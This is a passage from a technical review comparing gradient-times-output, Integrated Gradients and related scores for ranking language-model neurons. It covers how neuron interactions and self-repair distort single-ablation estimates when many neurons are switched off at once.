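*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) explains that the original IG paper dealt only with inputs and that later researchers adapted the method to neurons in different ways. The adaptations differ mainly in what they vary along the path.

When Integrated Gradients varies one neuron at a time, as in the proof above, each score equals that neuron's single-ablation effect. The sum of these scores over a layer can differ from the effect of ablating the whole layer at once.

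**A whole layer.** Let $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ be the outputs of all neurons in a layer, and let $F$ be a function of all of them. Multiplying every output by the same $\alpha$ and moving $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives neuron $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha\mathbf{x})\,d\alpha.$$

By the chain rule, $\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\alpha\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i x_i\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha\mathbf{x})$. Integrating both sides gives

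$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(\mathbf{x}) - F(\mathbf{0}).$$

The scores therefore sum to the effect of ablating the whole layer at once. This property is usually called completeness, as in *Week 7*, Bau Lab's course notes on attribution. One backward pass supplies the gradients for every neuron in the layer, so the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of neurons. However, all but the last of these gradients are computed with the whole layer partly switched off, so a neuron's score generally differs from the effect of ablating that neuron alone.

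Arora and colleagues apply IG to internal values, a method they call "IG-activations" and credit to Samuel Marks and colleagues. Their formula changes a single neuron's value, but they used ten backward passes in total. That is too few to score every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B separately, so they almost certainly changed the neurons in groups.

**The network's input.** Here the experimenter moves the input from a baseline, such as a blank text, to the actual text, and every neuron's output changes as a result. Kedar Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed a score for this path in 2018, called conductance. It adds up each small change in the neuron's output, multiplied by the gradient at that moment:

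$$\mathrm{Cond}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

Their original formula tracked the effect of each part of the input on the neuron separately, which appeared to require a lot of computation. Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues showed in the same year that these contributions combine into the expression above. Computing it requires only the neuron's output and gradient at each step, and one backward pass per step gives the gradients for all layers.

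If every route from input to output passes through a layer, the conductances of its neurons sum to the difference in $F$ between the two inputs. An MLP layer in a transformer does not meet this condition, because the residual stream carries information past it. The conductances of its neurons sum to only the part of the change in $F$ that passes through the layer.

Conductance and ablation measure different things. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on every input and $F$ equals that output. Ablating the neuron lowers $F$ by 1, but the neuron's conductance is 0 because its output never changes along the path. Conductance also depends on the baseline input. Bau Lab lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, average embeddings and random text among the options, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

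Michael Hanna and colleagues introduced a variant called IG-inputs in 2024, which averages the gradient over the input path, then multiplies that average by the neuron's total change. Arora and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation of conductance when the neuron's output changes at a steady rate. Otherwise, the two can differ noticeably. For example, if the neuron's output is $\alpha^2$ and $F$ is the square of that output, conductance gives 1, the full change in $F$, while IG-inputs gives 2/3.

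The costs differ by several orders of magnitude. For the MLP neurons in Phi-2, 50 steps require the following numbers of passes per input:

| What moves | What the scores sum to | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron at a time | The total of the single-ablation effects | 16,384,000 of each |
| One layer at a time | The effect of ablating that layer | 1,600 of each |
| The network's input | The change in $F$ that passes through the layer | 50 of each |

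Exact ablation, by comparison, needs 327,681 forward passes.

### Where the paths disagree

A two-neuron network shows why the choice of path matters. Let $F = \min(1, a + b)$, with $a = b = 1$. As in the earlier network that outputs the larger of two values, ablating either neuron alone leaves $F$ at 1, but ablating both lowers it to 0.

GxO gives each neuron 0, because the gradient is zero at $a = b = 1$. IG with one neuron moving also gives 0, because $b$ stays at 1 while $a$ moves from 0 to 1, so $F$ never changes. Both methods correctly estimate the effect of ablating either neuron alone. If the two neurons move together, $F = \min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to each neuron is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each neuron scores 0.5. These scores sum to 1, which is the effect of ablating both.

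In the earlier network $F = x_1x_2$, by contrast, GxO and the one-neuron path both give each neuron 1, its correct single-ablation effect. The layer path gives each neuron only 0.5, because the neuron's gradient equals $\alpha$ along that path and averages 0.5.

| Network | Effect of ablating one neuron | GxO and one-neuron IG | Layer IG | Effect of ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a+b)$ | 0 | 0 each | 0.5 each | 1 |
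| $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 1 each | 0.5 each | 1 |

Layer IG gives the same scores to two neurons that can replace each other in one network and two that are both essential in another. It divides the joint effect correctly in both networks, but we cannot tell from its scores what happens if we remove only one neuron.

Layer IG can still be the better guide to which neurons to switch off when more than one has to go, even though it estimates single ablations less accurately. Suppose we add a third neuron to the first network, so that $F = \min(1, a+b) + 0.3c$ and $c$ also equals 1. GxO and one-neuron IG score the neurons 0, 0 and 0.3, while layer IG scores them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. If we remove the one neuron with the lowest score, we remove $a$ or $b$ under GxO, which leaves $F$ unchanged, and $c$ under layer IG, which lowers $F$ by 0.3. If we remove the two with the lowest scores, we remove $a$ and $b$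 under GxO, which lowers $F$ by 1, and $c$ and one of the others under layer IG, which lowers $F$ by only 0.3.

Layer IG has no general guarantee for such choices, though. Its scores have to sum to the correct total only for the complete layer, and at an activation ratio of 30%, only part of the layer is removed.

### Comparisons on real models

If a closer approximation of the integral always led to a better choice of components, IG should beat first-order scores when researchers search for circuits. Arora and colleagues report results on a public benchmark that allow this comparison for Llama 3.1. The benchmark keeps a circuit of a given size, replaces everything else with activations from a contrasting prompt, and measures how far the circuit's performance is from the full model's. It averages this distance over many circuit sizes, so 0 is ideal. These are the means over five tasks, including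 name completion, arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions:

| Method | Mean distance from the full model |
|---|---|
| First-order scores for edges | 0.08 |
| IG for edges, moving the input | 0.10 |
| IG for edges, moving activations | 0.16 |
| First-order scores for components | 0.45 |
| IG for components | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.74 |

IG was slightly better than first-order scores for components, but worse for edges. Most of the gap for edges comes from the science questions. On the harder set, IG with moving activations had a distance of 0.37, against 0.18 for first-order scores. The components here are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the result may not carry over to neurons. It also comes from replacing many components at once, so it cannot show which method better estimates the effect of replacing one.

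Arora and colleagues' own experiments do use neurons. Llama 3.1 8B was tested on predicting the verb form that agrees with the subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences per task, kept the highest-scoring ones, replaced the rest with their average values, and tested the resulting model on 40 new pairs. IG with ten backward passes did worse than RelP, which needs only one. RelP multiplies a neuron's output, or its change in output between two prompts, by a modified gradient. During the backward pass, it treats the divisor in each normalization, the attention weights and part of the activation function as constants. About 200 neurons chosen by RelP reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and IG needed more neurons to do as well.

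The experiment did not include ordinary GxO, so it doesn't show how GxO compares with IG on neurons. It does undermine the idea that IG is the best available guide for choosing neurons, because RelP found smaller working sets even though it is designed to ignore some of the nonlinearity that IG tries to average over. On the benchmark, however, RelP's mean distance was 0.08, the same as for ordinary first-order edge scores, even though Arora and colleagues reported only the best-performing version of RelP.

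### Does similar task accuracy show that GxO is accurate?

Because GxO preserves about as much task accuracy as IG, Song and colleagues infer that it is accurate. This inference depends on two doubtful assumptions: that IG measures single-ablation effects in their experiment, and that similar task accuracy implies similar scores.

IG measures the effect of ablating a single neuron only if it varies one neuron's output at a time. The formula Song and colleagues give has this form, since they define $x$ as the output of one neuron. But their introduction says IG uses "interpolated input samples", which suggests varying the network's input. They cite advice to use more than 50 steps, but don't state how many they used or whether they varied neurons together.

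Timings from an earlier version of the work make it very unlikely that each neuron had its own path. Song, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Sparse Activation in Small Language Models*, report 53.17 seconds per token for IG, 3.72 for GxO and 0.11 for ranking neurons by output size, which needs only a forward pass. Even if every pass took 0.11 seconds, IG's 53.17 seconds would allow only about 480 passes. Moving each of Phi-2's neurons separately in ten steps would take more than 3 million forward passes, as well as the backward passes. Running passes in parallel would save time, but hardly by a factor of several thousand.

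The neurons therefore probably moved together, though the timings do not show whether this happened layer by layer, across all layers at once or through the input. The 14-fold ratio between IG and GxO does not give the number of steps either, because much of the measured time may be overhead. GxO took 34 times as long as a forward pass, though its passes should take only three times as long.

If the neurons moved together, the IG scores did not measure the effects of single ablations, so agreement with them would not show that GxO is accurate. In the $\min(1, a + b)$ network, GxO disagrees with layer IG but gives the exact effect of each single ablation.

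Even with the one-neuron path, task accuracy would be a weak test of how well a method estimates the ablation effect, because different selections of neurons can do equally well. At an activation ratio of 50%, Song and colleagues report BLEU scores (a measure of overlap with a reference answer, here out of 100) of 23.4 for IG, 22.5 for GxO and 25.3 for output size. Judged by task accuracy, output size would count as an accurate estimate of the ablation effect, although it does not use the gradient.

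The 2024 experiments by Song and colleagues better support a link between IG and GxO. They compared each answer with the intact model's answer instead of a reference answer. For Phi-2 on TruthfulQA, accuracy with IG and GxO stayed within 3 points of each other at every activation ratio tested below 100%, while accuracy with output size was as much as 34 points lower than with GxO. This suggests that IG and GxO selected similar neurons. But with 20% of neurons switched off, accuracy fell from 98.0 to 70.7 for IG and 72.5 for GxO, compared with 84.6 for output size. IG and GxO could therefore match closely because they share an error, and this test cannot tell whether they do.

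The sign of the scores may be one source of the ranking errors. The GxO and Integrated Gradients rankings both keep it, so the neurons with the most negative scores are switched off first. Both methods also score each neuron without accounting for which others will be removed. Both problems would remain even if GxO matched the single-ablation effects perfectly.

The similarity does not hold for every model. In the 2024 results for MobiLlama-1B, IG scored 45.6 at an activation ratio of 80% and GxO only 34.6. The 2026 results include no IG figures for Llama-3-8B, the largest model in the main comparison. One set of results for MobiLlama-0.5B on a headline-writing task has identical figures for IG and the plain gradient at all ten activation ratios, which looks like a copying error.

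Song and colleagues may be right that GxO is accurate for most neurons. Zhang and Wang's direct comparisons are much better evidence for that, although they did not set neuron outputs to zero. Testing the claim directly on Phi-2 would take little compute. At 0.11 seconds per forward pass, ablating 1,000 neurons one at a time would take about two minutes per token, roughly twice as long as the reported IG calculation. The sample should include plenty of neurons near the bottom of the GxO ranking, because sparse activation switches those off.

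## Why neurons interact, within a layer and across layers

Ablating neurons one at a time can show how well GxO estimates single ablations, but sparse activation switches off hundreds of thousands of neurons at once, and ablating some neurons changes how much the others matter. Within a layer, this happens because the rest of the network combines the neurons' outputs nonlinearly. Between layers, it happens even in a linear network, because earlier neurons affect the outputs of later ones.

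### Expanding the joint effect

Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the outputs of the neurons in one layer, and let $F$ be a function of all of them. Write $F_i$ for the derivative of $F$ with respect to $x_i$, and $H_{ij}$ for the second derivative with respect to $x_i$ and $x_j$, both taken in the intact network. Ablating a set $S$ changes each of its outputs by $-x_i$, so the Taylor expansion of the joint-ablation effect is

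$$\Delta_S = \sum_{i\in S} x_iF_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} x_ix_jH_{ij} + \dots$$

The first sum adds up the neurons' GxO scores. In the double sum, the terms with $i = j$ describe each neuron's own curvature, and they also appear in the expansion of its single-ablation effect. Subtracting the single-ablation effects leaves the interaction:

$$\Delta_S - \sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i = -\sum_{i<j} x_ix_jH_{ij} + \dots$$

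The factor of ½ disappears because each pair occurs twice in the double sum. Every remaining term, including the higher-order ones, involves at least two neurons. These terms don't appear in the expansion of any single $\Delta_i$, so even perfect estimates of every single-ablation effect would omit them.

$H_{ij}$ measures how much one neuron's gradient changes as the other's output changes. If $x_ix_jH_{ij}$ is positive, the two neurons depend on each other, and ablating both does less damage than the two separate ablations combined. If it is negative, each neuron can partly compensate for the other's absence, and ablating both does more damage than the separate ablations combined.

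If $F = ab$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the gradient is 3 with respect to $a$ and 2 with respect to $b$, so each neuron scores 6. Both scores are exact, since ablating either neuron lowers $F$ from 6 to 0. The scores sum to 12, but ablating both neurons lowers $F$ by only 6. $F$ is linear in each neuron separately, so the whole discrepancy comes from the mixed second derivative $H_{ab} = 1$, which contributes $-2 \cdot 3 \cdot 1 = -6$. After $a$ is ablated, $b$ still outputs 3, but its gradient has fallen from 2 to 0, so ablating it too doesn't change $F$.

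For two neurons, the interaction has an exact form that needs no series:

$$\Delta_{12} - \Delta_1 - \Delta_2 = -\int_0^{x_1}\!\!\int_0^{x_2} \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,dt\,ds.$$

The interaction therefore depends on the second derivative everywhere between the intact network and the network with both neurons ablated. In the $\min(1, a+b)$ network, the interaction is 1 but $H_{ab}$ is zero at the intact outputs, so adding the second-order pair terms to the GxO scores would not account for any of it.

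Tiny interactions can also add up. At an activation ratio of 30%, the 7,168 ablated neurons in each layer of Phi-2 form about 25.7 million pairs. Suppose each neuron has a single-ablation effect of 1 and each pair adds or subtracts 0.001. If all the pair terms have the same sign, they total about 25,700, more than three times the sum of the single effects. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and a typical total is about 5. Signs tend to agree when many neurons push the same quantity in the same direction. If $F = h(x_1 + \dots + x_N)$, for example, every pair has the same second derivative, $h''$.

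Zhang and Wang leave pair terms out of their second-order correction, arguing that these affect the total for a group of components but not the ranking of individual ones. This justifies the omission if the ranking is meant to order single-ablation effects, but not if it is used to choose a set. They estimate that measuring the pair terms requires on the order of $n^2$ Hessian-vector products, each of which takes roughly two backward passes. Within one layer it should take only $n$, because one product gives a neuron's second derivatives with all the others. A single product is enough to compute the total second-order term for a set we have already chosen, but not to choose the set.

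### A neuron's own terms and shared terms

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, used this kind of expansion to compare seven ways of scoring input features, such as the pixels of an image. They split the Hessian into its diagonal, which holds each feature's independent second-order effect, and its off-diagonal entries, which hold the interactions between features. They then worked out which terms each method includes. The same algebra applies to the outputs of neurons in one layer, except that the paper defines the change with the opposite sign.

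Gradient\*Input, the counterpart of GxO, keeps only the first-order term. Occlusion-1 sets one feature at a time to zero, as single ablation does for a neuron. It also includes all of the feature's own higher-order terms, but none of the terms shared with other features. Integrated Gradients moves all features together, so it includes shared terms too, and gives each feature half of every second-order term it shares with another.

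We can see both kinds of term in $F = a^2 + ab$, again with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$:

| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GxO | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Single ablation | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Layer IG | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Ablating both neurons lowers $F$ by 10, so the sum of the GxO scores is 10 too high. Of this excess, 4 comes from the curvature of $a^2$, which ablating $a$ alone would reveal. The other 6 comes from the interaction, which ablating one neuron at a time does not reveal.

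Deng and colleagues argue that a shared term should be divided only among the features that share it, in fractions that sum to 1, and they acknowledge that the right fractions depend on the case. No fixed fraction is right for choosing which neurons to ablate, because the effect of removing one neuron depends on which others have already been removed. Removing $a$ has an effect of 10 if $b$ is still present and 4 if $b$ has already been removed. Layer IG gives $a$ the average, 7, which is wrong in both cases.

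### What couples neurons in the same layer

Neurons in the same MLP block do not feed into one another, so ablating one leaves the outputs of the others unchanged. As Song and colleagues point out, only their gradients change. Those gradients depend on later computation that mixes the neurons' contributions, mainly normalization, attention and the activation functions of later neurons.

Normalization makes neurons interact because it divides all their outputs by the same number, the length of the residual vector. Suppose one neuron adds a part of length 2 to this vector, a second neuron adds a part of length 6, and everything else has length 3. If the three parts are perpendicular, the vector has length 7. Let $F$ be the component in the first neuron's direction after dividing by the length, so $F = 2/7 = 0.286$. The second neuron contributes nothing in that direction, but ablating it shortens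 the vector to 3.61 and raises $F$ to 0.555. Ablating the first neuron would now lower $F$ by 0.555, nearly twice the original 0.286, although its output is still 2. Its GxO score rises from 0.262 to 0.384.

The softmax in a later attention head makes neurons interact when they influence the same attention weight. Suppose a token's attention logit is 6 relative to the other tokens and two neurons contribute 3 each. Ablating either one lowers the attention weight from 0.998 to 0.953, a drop of 0.045. Ablating both lowers it to 0.5, a drop of 0.498, which is more than five times the sum of the separate drops. Ablating the first neuron lowers the logit to 3, where the attention weight's slope is 18 times steeper than at 6, so ablating the second has a much larger effect.

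Attention heads also multiply, because each head scales every position's value vector by an attention weight before adding the vectors together. One neuron can affect the weight while another affects the value. Many recent models multiply inside their MLP blocks as well. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists the formulas for Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In all four, a neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, passes one of them, called the gate, through an activation function, and multiplies the result by the other number. If one earlier neuron feeds the gate and another feeds the second number, the later neuron's output depends on both, much as $F = ab$ depends on $a$ and $b$.

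Older MLP blocks have no such product, but their activation functions still act as gates. A ReLU neuron that outputs $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ with $a = b = 1$ is active only when both inputs are present. Ablating either input lowers the output by 1, and ablating both also lowers it by 1.

### Neurons in different layers

Song and colleagues give the model's nonlinearity as the main reason that scores depend on one another. This is correct for neurons in one layer, because every $H_{ij}$ is zero when $F$ is linear in their outputs. The explanation is incomplete for neurons in different layers, because ablating an earlier neuron can change the outputs of later neurons as well as their gradients.

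In a linear chain, an earlier neuron outputs $x = 1$, a later neuron copies it so that $y = x$, and $F = y$. Both gradients and both outputs are 1, so GxO gives each neuron a score of 1. These scores are exact, because ablating either neuron lowers $F$ by 1. They sum to 2, but ablating both neurons lowers $F$ by only 1.

Neurons in a chain interact because their ablation switches multiply. Each neuron has a switch $s$ that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is ablated. Then $y = s_y s_x x$, and with $x = 1$ the output is $F = s_x s_y$. The network is linear in the activations but not in the switches. These switches are Mozer's gates, and the first derivatives of the output with respect to them are the GxO scores. The second-order interaction is the negative of the mixed second derivative with respect to two switches. That derivative is $x_ix_jH_{ij}$ for two neurons in one layer and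 1 for the chain, so the joint effect in the chain is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$.

A transformer neuron usually also has a direct route to the output. Suppose $F = x + y$ with $x = 1$ and $y = -0.5x$, so that the later neuron subtracts half of what the earlier one adds, and $F = 0.5$. Ablating $x$ removes its direct contribution of 1, but $F$ falls by only 0.5 because $y$ also goes to zero. GxO correctly gives $x$ a score of 0.5, because the gradient with respect to $x$ includes the route through $y$. If $y$ has already been ablated, however, $F$ is 1 and ablating $x$ lowers it by 1, twice the score. The first-order estimate therefore accounts for linear compensation as long as the compensating neuron is not ablated too.

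### When exact scores choose the wrong set

A nonlinear version causes more trouble. Let an earlier neuron output $a = 2$ and feed two later ones:

$$c = \max(0,\, a - 1) = 1, \qquad d = \max(0,\, 1.5 - 0.5a) = 0.5, \qquad F = c + d = 1.5.$$

A small increase in $a$ raises $c$ at a rate of 1 and lowers $d$ at a rate of 0.5. The gradient of $F$ with respect to $a$ is therefore 0.5, and the score of $a$ is 1. But ablating $a$ turns $c$ off and raises $d$ to 1.5, so $F$ stays at 1.5 and the true effect is 0.

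| Neuron | GxO | Single-ablation effect | Effect of removal once $a$ is ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | – |
| $c$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $d$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If we remove one neuron, exact effects give a better choice than GxO: they select $a$, whose removal leaves $F$ unchanged, while GxO selects $d$, whose removal lowers $F$ by 0.5. If we remove two, exact effects select $a$ and $d$, and GxO selects $d$ with either $a$ or $c$, which are tied. Removing any of these pairs reduces $F$ to zero. The best choice is to remove $a$ and $c$, which leaves $F$ unchanged because $d$ then supplies the full 1.5. GxO and exact ablation both rank $d$ below $c$, and that order is wrong once $a$ is removed. The gradients with respect to $c$ and $d$ are 1 throughout, so the changes come entirely from their outputs. In $F = ab$, the changes came from the gradients instead.

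A backup neuron may output 0 until another neuron is ablated. Suppose $F = a + b + n$ with $a = 2$, $b = \max(0, 1 - a)$ and $n = \max(0, a - 3)$. In the intact network, $b$ and $n$ both output 0, both have a gradient of 1, and ablating either changes nothing. Once $a$ is ablated, $b$ outputs 1 and $n$ still outputs 0. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical outputs, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model, so no score built from these three quantities can tell them apart.

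The effect of ablating a neuron $u$ after a set $S$ has been ablated exactly equals its single-ablation effect plus every interaction between $u$ and a nonempty subset of $S$. In the example with $c$ and $d$, the interaction between $a$ and $d$ is 1, so the effect of ablating $d$ after $a$ is $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$. The interaction between $a$ and $c$ is −1, so the effect of ablating $c$ after $a$ is $1 - 1 = 0$. If $S$ contains ten neurons, there are 1,023 interactions to add up. We can still measure the total with two runs, one with $S$ ablated and one with $S$ and $u$ ablated, but the result holds only for that $S$.

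### Self-repair in language models

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Signs of redundancy appeared well before large language models. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, zeroed growing sets of neurons in small image classifiers with hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons. They report that this often did more damage than the total from ablating each neuron alone, and cite Richard Meyes and colleagues for the same finding with pairs of neurons. They attribute it to the many neurons that can partly replace one another in networks with more neurons than they need. The experiments zeroed neurons in groups, much as sparse activation does, but the networks were tiny by current standards.

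In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP block at the final position with its output on other prompts. Before and after each replacement, they measured how much every block added to the logit of the model's preferred answer, excluding any effect through later blocks.

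In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 increased the contribution of the attention block in layer 20. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. This compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the lost contribution and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. The compensation was usually incomplete, so ablation still gave some indication of importance.

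This model was trained without dropout, a method that switches units off at random during training, so dropout can't explain this robustness. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break parts of a network and so favor backups, though they call this conjecture. Their experiment replaced whole blocks, so it provides no evidence about individual neurons.

Gong and colleagues measured the interaction in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Three attention heads do much of the copying of the name to the output. Ablating them lowered the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven heads together lowered the logit difference 1.9 times as much as the sum of their separate effects. When they instead ablated the three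 heads and held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the change in the backups had limited the drop.

They then tested whether scores from the intact model could identify the eight backups among the remaining heads. Their measure was the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5:

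| Score | Chance of ranking a backup higher |
|---|---|
| Exact single ablation | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| Best score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Growth in ablation effect once the three heads are gone | 0.941 |

Exact ablation did slightly worse than the first-order estimate, so its extra accuracy did not help find the backups. When Gong and colleagues ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the growth score fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general. The growth score was much less informative across twelve further test cases, where its rank correlation with the repair each head carried out averaged only 0.123, although it was positive in eleven of them.

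### How much larger models repair

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same task to compare models of different sizes. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name and compared the direct contribution this removed with the actual fall in the logit difference. The gap is the repair, which they divided into three parts. Suppression heads lower the predicted name's logit by less than usual, other heads and MLP blocks change their contributions, and the final normalization changes its divisor. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads caused 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from the other heads and MLP blocks, and about 0.14 from normalization.

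Repair was weaker in the largest models. When the ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, Pythia-410M restored about 0.55, slightly more than it lost, while Pythia-12B restored only about 0.12. One reason is that the suppression heads in Pythia-410M normally subtract about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in Pythia-12B, so the smaller model has more suppression to release.

Gupta and colleagues also ablated retrieval heads while holding the responding heads at their normal outputs. These are the falls in the logit difference for four of their six Pythia models, as percentages of the direct contribution removed (0.80 to 0.89 logits):

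| Model | All heads free to respond | Backups held | Backups and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | −8% | 10% | 91% |
| 2.8B | 54% | 148% | 199% |
| 6.9B | 68% | 81% | 109% |
| 12B | 68% | 103% | 120% |

In the 410M model, ablating the retrieval heads slightly improves the answer, so they look dispensable, but only because other heads change their outputs in response. In the 12B model, holding these backup heads at their normal outputs increases the damage by about half, so large models have working backups even though their overall repair is small. Holding a head at its normal output is milder than ablating it, because the head still makes its usual contribution. The table therefore shows how much the effect of ablation depends on the backups' response, but not the full damage from ablating both groups.

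The decline with size may be specific to this task. The 6.9B model repaired only about a third of the loss, while McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in a model of nearly the same size. They tested factual recall and replaced whole blocks, so the results differ in more than model size. Weaker repair in large models on one task would not make one-shot rankings reliable for them in general.

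### Is the response linear?

These studies ablated heads or whole blocks. Ahmad and colleagues worked mainly with MLP neurons, in instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried more than half of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues gradually moved these neurons' outputs from their normal values to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much 81 later neurons and similar directions contributed to the right answer.

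For 68 of the 81, the contribution changed nearly linearly with the core signal. As the core signal weakened, 52 of these supported the right answer more or opposed it less, while the other 16 changed in the same direction as the core signal. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at settings in between, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The 52 to 16 split is not an estimate for neurons in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsehood.

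They therefore argue that the later neurons are always coupled to the core, much as $y = -0.5x$ is coupled to $x$ in the linear example, and that self-repair is the removal of their opposition when the core is ablated rather than a special reaction to damage. In the four models, the strength of the coupling also correlated at 0.55 to 0.82 with how closely the core neurons' output weights matched the later neurons' input weights. This correlation is weaker support than it seems, because the match predicted the later neurons' ordinary effects about equally well.

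Normalization contributed little. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalization. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalization divisors in GPT-2, the backups still grew about 80% as much.

The accuracy of GxO depends on whether compensation is linear or works more like $d$, which makes up the whole loss only when $a$ is far from its normal value. A gradient taken in the intact network includes linear compensation, so this self-repair causes no error in the estimated effect of a single ablation. It still produces an interaction when the ablated set includes the compensating neurons. For example, in $F = x + y$ with $y = -0.5x$ and $x = 1$, both scores are exact for ablating each neuron alone and sum to 0, but ablating both neurons lowers $F$ by 0.5.

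The straight lines also may not extend to zero ablation. For a core neuron that outputs, say, 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to outputs between 1 and 3, which excludes zero. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement pushes its output past its value on the false one, where they found the response levels off. Zeroing it on the false statement moves its output further from its value on the true one, which strengthens the signal that ablation was supposed to remove.

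## How interdependence distorts importance rankings

A one-shot ranking uses the scores only to order neurons, so an error matters only if it changes which neurons fall below the cut-off. The size of an error does not determine whether it changes the order.

### When two neurons swap places

Let $s_i$ be the score of neuron $i$, $t_i$ the effect that the score should estimate, and $e_i = s_i - t_i$ the error. Suppose neuron $i$ has a higher score than neuron $j$. Neuron $j$ has the larger true effect exactly when

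$$e_i - e_j > s_i - s_j.$$

The scores therefore rank two neurons in the wrong order only if the difference between their errors exceeds the gap between their scores. If the scores are 0.50 and 0.40 and the errors are 0.30 and 0.25, the true effects are 0.20 and 0.15. Both scores are more than twice the true effects, but their order is right. With smaller errors of 0.08 and −0.05, the true effects are 0.42 and 0.45, and the order is wrong.

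An error that is the same for every neuron doesn't change their ranking. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that errors are partly shared, with many components having errors of the same sign on a single prompt. They measured a small sample of components exactly, took the median error and shifted the estimates for all the unmeasured components by that amount. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this gave an average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same running time to measure the highest-scoring neurons exactly. The shift makes the estimates more accurate, but it can't improve the ranking among the neurons that receive it because they all move by the same amount.

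A shared error can still change rankings by absolute value. If two neurons have true effects of 0.3 and −0.2 and share an error of −0.2, their scores are 0.1 and −0.4. The signed order is still right, but the second neuron has the larger absolute score.

The effect of a scoring error also depends on which neurons are ranked together. Song and colleagues rank neurons within each layer and keep the same fraction of every layer, so an error that shifts all of a layer's scores equally doesn't affect which neurons they keep. With a single threshold for the whole network, the same error would change how many neurons each layer keeps.

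When we ablate many neurons, the relevant effect of neuron $i$ is the effect of ablating it after a set $S$ has gone. Writing this as $\Delta_{i\mid S}$, we can split the error in two:

$$e_i = (s_i - \Delta_i) + (\Delta_i - \Delta_{i\mid S}).$$

The first bracket is the error in estimating the effect of ablating one neuron alone, and the second comes from interactions between neurons. In the earlier example where $d$ compensates for the loss of $a$, the scores of $c$ and $d$ are exact for single ablations, but the second bracket is 1 for $c$ and −1 for $d$. This difference of 2 is larger than the gap of 0.5 between their scores, so the two neurons swap places in the ranking.

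### Crowding near the cut-off

Each layer of Phi-2 has 10,240 MLP neurons but only 32 attention heads. Song and colleagues argue that errors do more harm among MLP neurons, because even modest noise can shift the ranks of thousands of borderline neurons but is less likely to change which of the 32 heads are chosen.

Suppose the true effects in a layer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. Neurons next to each other in the true ranking then differ by about 0.0001, and heads by about 0.03. On average, about 41 neurons that belong above the cut-off fall below it, and about 41 that belong below it land above it. For heads, the average is 0.13 in each direction.

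Both numbers are 0.4% of the layer, though. The neurons that change places also have nearly equal effects, because the loss from a swap is always smaller than the difference between the two errors. Having more neurons makes swaps more common, but if single effects added up, the wrong choices would still lose about 0.01% of the layer's total effect, the same share as for heads.

Real scores are unlikely to be spread this evenly, and if most of them cluster near zero, a cut-off there will produce more swaps. Because neurons interact, even a swap between neurons with nearly equal scores can be harmful if a tiny error puts two neurons that can replace each other below the cut-off.

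### How well the scores rank single effects

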